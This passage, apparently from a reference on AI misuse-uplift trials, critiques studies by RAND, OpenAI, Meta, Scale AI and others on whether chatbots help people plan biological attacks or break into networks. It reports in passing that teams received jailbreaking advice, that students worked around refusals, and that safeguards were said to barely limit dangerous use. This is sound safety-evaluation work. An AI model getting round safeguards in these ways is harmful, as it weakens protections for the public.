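In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios from a set of ten, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the medical conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

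When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They did no better or worse than the control group at choosing the course of action, but they did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

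The transcripts help explain why the models' knowledge didn't reach users. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. Users supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

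Even more was lost after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant relied on the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

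Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams while their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

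This comparison differs from the ones in surgery and schools because the 94.9% comes from a model with no user. An explanatory trial would give the model to capable, well-trained people, who might score between the model alone and the participants in this trial. The trial was also artificial in that nobody was ill and participants earned £2.25. Someone with a real headache might have asked more questions. The data are from 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, but say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with it.

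### Does the same shrinkage apply to misuse?

If a trial under ideal conditions found that AI doubled the success rate, these precedents wouldn't give an official a standard discount for estimating the effect on ordinary users. The benefit of carotid surgery fell by more than half, six of the seven school programmes lost nearly all their effect, and NELI lost none. Part of the fall in schools was statistical, and part of the fall in surgery's benefit came from better drugs.

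Some causes of shrinkage apply to AI misuse more than others. School programmes became less effective because expertise passed through a chain of trainers, but every user of an AI model gets the same model. The failures that Bean and colleagues observed are more relevant, because a novice attempting a dangerous task may not know which details to mention or which of several suggestions is right. This would probably be harder with unfamiliar laboratory work than with common symptoms. Safeguards should reduce the uplift further.

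However, poor adherence matters less in misuse than in medicine or education. A school programme that half the teachers ignore fails half the pupils. But if most would-be attackers give up on the AI after an hour, the danger comes from the few who continue, and a small average effect can hide a large effect on them. These attackers also choose to use AI, whereas trial participants use it because a researcher assigned it to them.

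The biggest difference is how fast ordinary conditions change. ACAS couldn't make the average surgeon as safe as the surgeons in the trial, but AI companies can build much of what a skilled user does today into their products. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and that medical chatbots will need similar skills. A model that asked for the missing details would make up for a user's inexperience, much as NELI's scripts may have made up for inexperienced staff. Results from expert prompting could therefore be a fair guide to what novices achieve a year later.

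The control arm also changes, as it did when drugs for stroke prevention improved. If ordinary search engines start to include capable AI, a trial may find that adding a chatbot makes little difference. Measured uplift would then fall even though the public had become more able to do dangerous things.

For these reasons, a negative result from an uplift trial doesn't stay informative for as long as one in medicine. Treweek and Zwarenstein argue that once a treatment with a well-understood mechanism has failed under ideal conditions, it needs no more trials. This is reasonable for a drug, because the drug doesn't change. A well-run trial that finds no uplift under ideal conditions is reassuring about the model it tested, but researchers will need to repeat it when a much better model comes out.

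## Short exercises in planning an attack or breaking into a system

The earliest misuse trials gave people between an hour and seven weeks to write a plan for an attack or break into a practice network. RAND, OpenAI and Meta each published one in 2024, and none reported a statistically significant uplift. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the reasons for these results still matter for interpreting newer trials of the same kind.

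### RAND's planning teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that RAND ran in 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two chatbots, called LLM A and LLM B. A typical team had a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone who knew language models. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The teams couldn't use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English.

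Both chatbots kept their safeguards. The teams received a two-page guide to using the chatbots, with advice on jailbreaking, which is wording a request to get around a model's refusals.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of a plan's biological and operational scores. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. The geometric mean suits these plans because one whose biology doesn't work will fail even if its logistics are good.

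| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

On average, the eight teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than the four without. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

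With so few teams, one odd team could shift the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4, which made up a quarter of the control arm, spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise and then scored poorly. Without scenario 4, the chatbot teams' deficit would grow from 0.22 to nearly 0.6. Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams, but that is probably too low. They say the exercise could detect a gap of about 1.0. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, detecting a gap of 0.22 would take about twenty times as many teams, or some 250.

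The chat logs suggest why the chatbots didn't help. LLM A refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching. LLM B answered more readily, but users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Another team said LLM B had given them the information they needed, but their plan was the worst of the twelve.

RAND also ran three teams outside the main comparison. Two had little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all fifteen. These teams were the most like the novice in the standard target, but both had a chatbot, so their results can't show whether it helped. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and wrote the best plan, which scored 5.24, mainly because its members read scientific papers carefully. The score may also be too high, because only four experts marked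 the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The exercise can't support that conclusion, because it measured how much two chatbots with safeguards helped a few teams, and a model that refuses to answer may still be capable of answering. Their closing caution, that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", fits the findings better.

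### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 100 people worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. It paid the experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

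The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. OpenAI trained participants to get good answers from a model and gave them time to practise and ask questions. Anyone in the control arm who used generative AI faced disqualification. A proctor watched the experts' screens, and staff took away their mobile phones.

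Participants had five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody would learn a complete process. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had used the AI.

AI access raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. Participants with AI were no faster, and their answers were no more original. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was inconclusive, since none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

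The larger gain among experts doesn't establish that people need expertise to benefit from AI, because the experts also used a model without the safeguards the students faced. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students lost time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

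### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI compared the two arms separately on five measures, for each of five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If the AI had no effect at all, 50 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 50 tests would need a p-value below 0.1%. None of OpenAI's comparisons met the corrected threshold, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test.

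The psychologist Gary Marcus criticised OpenAI's use of this correction in a newsletter essay. He argues that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons with no hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the AI makes people more accurate, and one test of total accuracy would have answered it. Marcus thinks that the company made a real result disappear, probably by accident, which is the reverse of what dishonest researchers do. He adds that nine of the ten accuracy comparisons favoured the AI arm, and that a sample of 25 people per arm could never have shown that the AI was harmless.

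The correction made effects much harder to detect. With 25 people in each arm, a single one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. With a significance threshold of 0.1%, the effect must be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, which is very large for help with a written task.

One can reasonably reply to Marcus that OpenAI reported dozens of results and didn't single out one as the main test. A researcher who can choose the most important measure after seeing the data can usually find a statistically significant result, and corrections are meant to prevent this. Marcus asks for a follow-up with a single test registered in advance, which would not need a correction.

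Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. He counts how many experts scored at least 8 out of 10, finds that the AI arm did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If the AI arm happened to include a few stronger experts, all five results would tend to favour it. He also notes that four of 25 experts with AI reached the threshold on one task, compared with one of 25 without. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the AI arm's favour about one time in six.

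Marcus is still right on the main point. Total accuracy was the natural measure for OpenAI's question, and it showed a difference. The trial is better evidence of a small real effect on written answers than of no effect. OpenAI itself interpreted the results as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. It also warned that standard statistical methods guard against false positives, even though missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

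### What a plan score measures

A plan score is a surrogate outcome, because nobody has to carry out the plan. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. OpenAI's staff were surprised at how much dangerous information participants could find without AI. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, the staff suspect that getting laboratory access and practical expertise is a bigger obstacle than finding information. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly says that developers' tests in general arguably miss physical bottlenecks, and suggests that trials with physical work are probably needed to answer the sceptics.

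Plan scores can also exaggerate how much AI helps. Language models write long answers full of relevant detail, whereas people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI says this may partly explain the gain in completeness it measured. A novice who pastes in a thorough answer without understanding it would get a good mark but might still fail at the first step in a laboratory.

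The scoring rules can also hide differences. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in the same part of the task. This is realistic, because a failed step stops the work. But Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. In RAND's exercise, two plans could get the same score for different reasons. Walsh suggests comparing what the plans got wrong, which would also help people designing defences.

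Nobody knows how much a higher score increases the danger. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning but admitted that it had no good way to set the threshold. An average gain of 0.88 could mean that every expert improved slightly or, much more worryingly, that a few improved enormously while the rest gained nothing.

Still, plan scores can cover parts of an attack that laboratory trials leave out. RAND's teams had to choose a target and plan how to find materials and avoid the police, as well as work out the biology. Researchers can't safely let participants practise most of these steps, so a written plan may be the only way to study them.

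### Anthropic's acquisition trial

In its 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic described a controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan and acquire a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses this trial to argue that such tests can provide valuable information, but may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the methods. Paskov and colleagues also cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that left out important details of its methods because of safety concerns.

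The problem is wider than one company. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were not expected to be published at all, for commercial or security reasons. Epoch AI accepts that developers may withhold details to avoid spreading dangerous information, but doubts that this fully explains how little they publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. This would also help with Walsh's concern that a company testing its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, while outside researchers often can't get the unreleased or unrestricted models they would need.

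### Breaking into practice networks

Hacking trials depend less on judges, because a participant either gets into a practice machine or doesn't. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial Meta ran to assess its Llama 3 405B model. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered, some of them experienced hackers and others novices. They worked for one hour with a search engine and then for one hour with the model as well, through a chat window. The researchers measured how quickly participants worked and how much of the attack they completed.

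The model did not improve completion rates by a statistically significant amount, though novices benefited marginally. Wan and colleagues warn that success varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only large effects.

Comparing people with themselves normally reduces this sort of noise, but here everyone worked without the model first. By the second hour, participants had already practised for an hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. They might also have been tired, which would make it look less useful. Half of them should have started with the model. An hour is also very little time to learn to use an unfamiliar assistant.

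In *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), researchers recruited 40 people and paid each 1,000 yuan (about $140) for completing the study. They paired participants who had similar experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), and also took account of experience with language models. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use AI. This pairing avoids the problem Meta's researchers had, because the AI arm can't end up with most of the skilled hackers by chance. The trial is still small. The one Aguirre and colleagues ran for Britain's AI Security Institute had almost four times as many participants.

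The participants had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network, with no inside information about it. The AI arm used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The control arm could not use any language model. The researchers found that an AI agent working without a human failed to gain a foothold on any of the network's internal machines. This matters for any uplift study, because once an agent can complete the whole attack alone, every participant who starts it will succeed, and the trial will mostly measure the agent rather than how much it helps a person.

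### Scores against the standard target

These scores use the target from earlier in this reference, a novice working alone with publicly released models. OpenAI's two groups have separate columns because they differed in expertise and the model they used. A dash means no score was assigned.

| Domain | RAND | OpenAI, students | OpenAI, experts | Meta | 2026 hacking trial | Reasons for notable scores |
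|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | RAND put relevant expertise on each team; OpenAI's experts had doctorates; its students had some biology |
| Recruitment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Researchers sought out every participant |
| Setting | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | OpenAI's experts worked at a secure site without phones |
| Organisation | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 3 | The experts had training and a model that didn't refuse; RAND supplied only a short guide, but also teammates |
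| Flexibility of delivery | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Each participant had one assigned AI system, with limited hours |
| Flexibility of adherence | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 3 | Participants could ignore the AI, and some of OpenAI's did; the 2026 trial paid people on completion |
| Follow-up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | RAND allowed seven weeks; the others allowed between one and eight hours |
| Primary outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Written work is further from real harm than a practice intrusion |
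| Primary analysis | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – | RAND and OpenAI compared the arms as assigned, however much people used the AI |

All five columns have low scores for recruitment, delivery and follow-up, so these trials are fairly explanatory overall. But several of the low scores come from features that made uplift harder to find.

### Choices that favour uplift and choices that hide it

Safeguards probably made the biggest difference in the biology trials. OpenAI's experts could get a direct answer to any question, while RAND's teams spent part of their 80 hours trying to get past a chatbot's refusals. RAND's choice was more realistic for an ordinary user in 2023, but a new jailbreak or an open model without safeguards could quickly change the result. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards, and say that future models may be more capable and less restricted.

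The choice of participants can raise or lower the measured uplift. Experts ask better questions and can spot wrong answers, which helps them use a model. But they also already know more, so the model has less to add. RAND put someone with biological experience on each team, which may have supplied much of the help that a chatbot would otherwise have given. OpenAI found a larger gain among experts, while Meta found a marginal benefit for novices. These results suggest different answers about who benefits more, and neither is strong evidence.

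A short time limit is usually thought to hide uplift, because people need time to learn a tool and carry out a long project. It can also exaggerate uplift if AI mainly saves time, since people with AI will be ahead after five hours but people without it may catch up after a few weeks. One of RAND's teams said that its chatbot "just saves time" and offered nothing that wasn't already in the literature. The limit in OpenAI's trial doesn't seem to have been tight, as only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the typical participant took about three hours. But a determined attacker would keep working after producing a first answer.

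Participants' lack of practice with language models mostly leads trials to underestimate uplift. About half of the students in OpenAI's study used language models every day outside the study, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no relation between earlier use and accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out. Removing the model's web browsing and other tools also put the AI arm at a disadvantage. These trials had little statistical power because their samples were small.

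These differences make OpenAI's null result for experts more informative than RAND's. RAND's result is little evidence of what the models could do, because safeguards, experienced teams and a tiny sample all made uplift hard to find. The experts in OpenAI's study had training, an unrestricted model and an outcome measure that rewarded long written answers, and they still gained less than one point out of ten. That is some evidence that GPT-4, used without tools, was not a great help to experts with written planning. The study didn't test how much novices would have gained from the unrestricted model, because OpenAI didn't give it to the students.

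## Novices answering biology questions with AI help

The students in OpenAI's study had five hours and one chatbot without web access. In 2025, the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, an organisation that writes many of the biology tests for AI models, gave novices up to 13 hours and several of the best models then available. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Christina Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer) that novices with AI did far better than novices without it. How much this matters for misuse depends on how much a better score on a biology test reflects a greater ability to cause harm.

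### Two groups and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues counted people as novices if they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer computing tasks. Each usually did one task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an arm. The first group earned $28 an hour and the second $50.

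| Test | Subject | Group | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | Non-science | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | Non-science | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | Non-science | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | Non-science | 28 | 1.5 hours |
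| World Class Biology | Advanced research problems | Non-science | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | Non-science | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | DNA design and laboratory robots | Science | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in several parts | Science | 1 | 13 hours |

People in the AI arm could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, in any combination. They could also use Claude Opus 4 once Anthropic released it halfway through the study. Once an hour, they could ask Google's Deep Research to search the web and write a report. The control arm could search the web but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. Participants in both arms recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour, and could stop if they were no longer making progress.

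### A fourfold gain in the odds

After statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives odds equivalent to a success rate of about 18%, which is a risk ratio of about 3.6. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% in the AI arm if the control arm's accuracy was 5%.

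The ratio is large partly because the control arm scored very low. On three of the tests, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list and got no credit for a partly correct selection. AI access raised scores from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the pathogen test. The AI arm's selections were also closer to the correct ones at every half-hour checkpoint, so the gain doesn't depend on all-or-nothing marking.

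The biggest gap was on a DNA design task in ABC-Bench, where the AI arm averaged 77.8% and the control arm 16.7%. Fifteen people did each of the computing tasks, and these averages would match seven successes among nine people in the AI arm and one among six in the control arm. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. On the hardest ABC-Bench task, both arms scored zero.

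Long-Form Virology was the only test on which AI didn't help. The control arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both arms the published paper that explained the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tests may have come from finding the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because few people did the task and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

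Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on the virology test against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the pathogen test against 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The 5.5-point lead in virology is also smaller than the standard error of the AI arm's score, which is about six points if the arm answered each of the test's 60 questions once.

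### The models did better without the novices

On most tests, the best model scored higher when the researchers gave it the questions directly than novices did with its help.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 44% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average of models) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
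| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

The o3 score is for the full virology test and comes from *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test.

Bean and colleagues found a similar gap with medical chatbots, but their participants had to describe symptoms in their own words. Here participants had the whole question in writing and could paste it into the chat. They still lost marks, perhaps because they used a weaker model or rejected a correct answer. In about half of their notes, participants doubted which AI answer to trust. One got conflicting answers from Claude and Gemini to a virology question and did more research.

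Some participants found the questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason. This is a simpler explanation for the novices' lead on the exam than the one Zhang and colleagues suggest, which is the value of working back and forth with a model. With only 18 questions, the lead of seven percentage points also amounts to little more than one correct answer.

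Participants could paste the questions into a model, so a novice who copied every answer from the best model would score about as well as the model without understanding any biology. This is a problem for the whole design because the study then measures the models' accuracy, less whatever is lost when people second-guess them.

### Did safeguards fail?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants in the AI arm had little difficulty getting dual-use information (information that could serve research or harm) despite the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence for this is weak. The 89.6% is the share of participants for whom a language model found no complaints about refusals in the notes they wrote after each task. The suggested topics for the notes didn't include safeguards, so some participants may have met refusals and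 not mentioned them.

The percentage doesn't seem to be a share of people, either. The study had 57 participants, but the percentages reported for the AI arm's notes fit only a total of 77. That total probably counts some people several times, once for each test they worked on. The same language model applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of the control arm, which had no AI, and to 25% of the AI arm. The labelling was unreliable unless the label means something other than its name suggests.

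Most of the questions were about laboratory problems that a legitimate researcher might have, so there was little reason for a model to refuse them. But when the researchers gave Long-Form Virology, one of the more sensitive tasks, to four models directly, two refused most or all of it. Newer models are stricter on some tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC-Bench* that GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused every attempt at the benchmark's most sensitive task, even though they had worded the task to hide its purpose.

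Zhang and colleagues also propose having models give plausible but wrong answers to dangerous questions, because users can easily recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. No arm of their study received deliberately wrong answers, so the study did not test this idea directly.

### Ten people and hundreds of answers

The ten people in the non-science group gave roughly 390 answers, or about 39 each. With that many answers, one can estimate quite precisely how much AI helped those ten people, but much less precisely how much it would help other novices.

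Suppose AI raises the scores of half of all novices by 10 points and the other half by 30, for an average gain of 20. In a sample of ten people, chance variation in who takes part adds a standard error of about 3 points to the estimate. Recruiting more people would reduce this sampling error, but asking each person a thousand more questions would not. A statistical model can widen the confidence interval to account for the error, but it can't correct for a sample unlike the target users.

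These ten were unusual in some ways. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff working in person. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, acknowledges that some participants in both groups had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, and one control participant's notes mention past laboratory work. People who test chatbots for a living are likely to get more out of them than most novices would.

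Comparing people with themselves also has drawbacks. Something a participant learned from AI on one question could help them answer the next one without AI, which would shrink the measured uplift. Low motivation when working without AI could inflate it. Someone who knows that a chatbot would answer the question in a minute may not search the web very hard for 90 minutes, particularly with no bonus for a correct answer.

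### A correct answer is not a completed experiment

Among trained biologists, a good score on a virology test probably goes with good laboratory work, because the same training produces both. A novice who copies answers from a chatbot gets the score without the training. So even if the test is a fair guide to what experts can do, it can be a poor one for novices using AI.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They chose their models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet novices with those models were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices without them. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given the novices incorrect advice. This is compatible with the test results, because o3 beat most experts with a score of only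 44%, so it got more than half of the questions wrong.

Mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test. If a project required five correct decisions in a row, each as hard as a question on the virology test, someone with the control arm's 5.1% accuracy would have almost no chance of success, and someone with the AI arm's 27.7% would have only about a 0.2% chance. Real projects are less demanding than this, since most decisions are easier than these questions and people can try again after a failure. But they have to notice the failure first, and the novices were poor judges of their own answers. When people in the AI arm said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

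A computer task is a better surrogate if a machine will do the physical work. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the code for a laboratory robot to join harmless pieces of DNA. A human assistant described the equipment layout and passed on any error messages. All three attempts worked, a better success rate than in simulation. According to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay comparing the Scale AI study with the laboratory trial, the important gap in the evidence is that nobody has tested a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

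The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a planned study that will randomly assign about 150 biology students to write or correct laboratory protocols with either AI or a web search. Specialists who don't know which group each protocol came from will score it and then try to carry it out with harmless organisms. This would show directly whether protocols with higher scores work more often in the lab.

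### Scores against the standard target

The target is again a novice working alone with publicly released models, and a dash means no score was assigned.

| Domain | Non-science group | Science group | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3 | 2 | No biology expertise, but some had tested AI models; the second group also had to know Python |
| Recruitment | 1 | 1 | The researchers found and paid everyone |
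| Setting | 2 | – | Most people doing written tasks worked in person as staff |
| Organisation | 4 | 4 | Released models with safeguards on, and no expert helper |
| Flexibility of delivery | 4 | 4 | Free choice among many models, apart from the limit on Deep Research |
| Flexibility of adherence | 3 | 3 | The researchers encouraged AI use, but people could stop when stuck |
| Follow-up | 2 | 2 | Generous time for each task, but half-hourly reports and recorded chats |
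| Primary outcome | 1 | 2 | Test questions for one group; designs and working code for the other |
| Primary analysis | – | – | |

The AI help was more realistic than in any of the 2024 trials. RAND and OpenAI gave each team or participant a single chatbot, whereas real users can compare several. The outcome for the non-science group was the least realistic, since it consisted entirely of test questions. Most of the artificial features also make uplift easier to find. Participants were used to AI models and had well-defined problems they could paste into a chat window. The result is therefore closer to an upper estimate of how much these models helped ordinary novices, at least for knowledge of this kind.

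### What question tests are good for

The study still has an advantage over laboratory work because it isolates the knowledge barrier. A novice in a laboratory can fail because of bad advice or poor manual skills, and researchers can't tell which from the final result. A written test removes the second cause. The results are good evidence that by mid-2025 AI had made specialist knowledge much easier for untrained people to get. That matters most for people who already have practical skills or can pay someone who has them.

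Question tests are also easy to repeat. SecureBio ran four of the novices' tests on GPT-5.5 during eight days of access in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test, and it exceeded the experts' scores on all four. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes later runs of three of the four tests on a newer model. Repeating the trial with people would take longer, but it wouldn't need a laboratory or biological materials.

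These tests were once most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that couldn't answer the questions was unlikely to help much with the knowledge a difficult project requires. Now that the best models outscore experts, a high score no longer distinguishes a model that could guide a novice through an experiment from one that is only good at tests. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of model scores partly to detect when a test has become too easy to be informative. A new trial with human participants would have the same problem, because novices who had learned to trust the models would score well by copying their answers.

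## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 and its reanalysis

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to find out whether AI would help them with hands-on work, which a chatbot can't do for them. The few earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and in November researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of one of the tasks.

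### What the participants had to do

The five tasks resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants started with pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into a larger molecule and copying it in bacteria) and virus production (getting cells to make a virus that doesn't cause disease). The last task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA in a sample. For safety, the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out a complete workflow.

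Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a protocol, work out which machines to use, and order materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them only laboratory safety. Participants could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, although they had to practise pipetting first and grow cells before they could make virus. The RNA task opened only in session 23 of 39.

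About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Most had very little practical experience, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of it. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, which is higher than roughly five in six people score, so the participants were not typical adults.

Before randomization, the researchers gave all participants four hours of general training in AI use, with exercises on writing prompts, uploading images and dealing with answers the AI made up. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Training both arms is an explanatory design choice, though four hours probably made little difference given the 156 hours of laboratory time that followed.

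The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. That included models released during the trial, such as GPT-5, which came out with about two weeks left. Participants in both arms had to work alone and were not allowed to study the tasks at home.

The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both arms before the scientists measured them. Participants reported less cheating than some researchers fear in such trials. Four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using an AI tool once or occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. Another seven didn't answer the question.

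The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, according to the METR post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. He adds that most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model on the same participants would be cheap.

### Nine successes among 153 people

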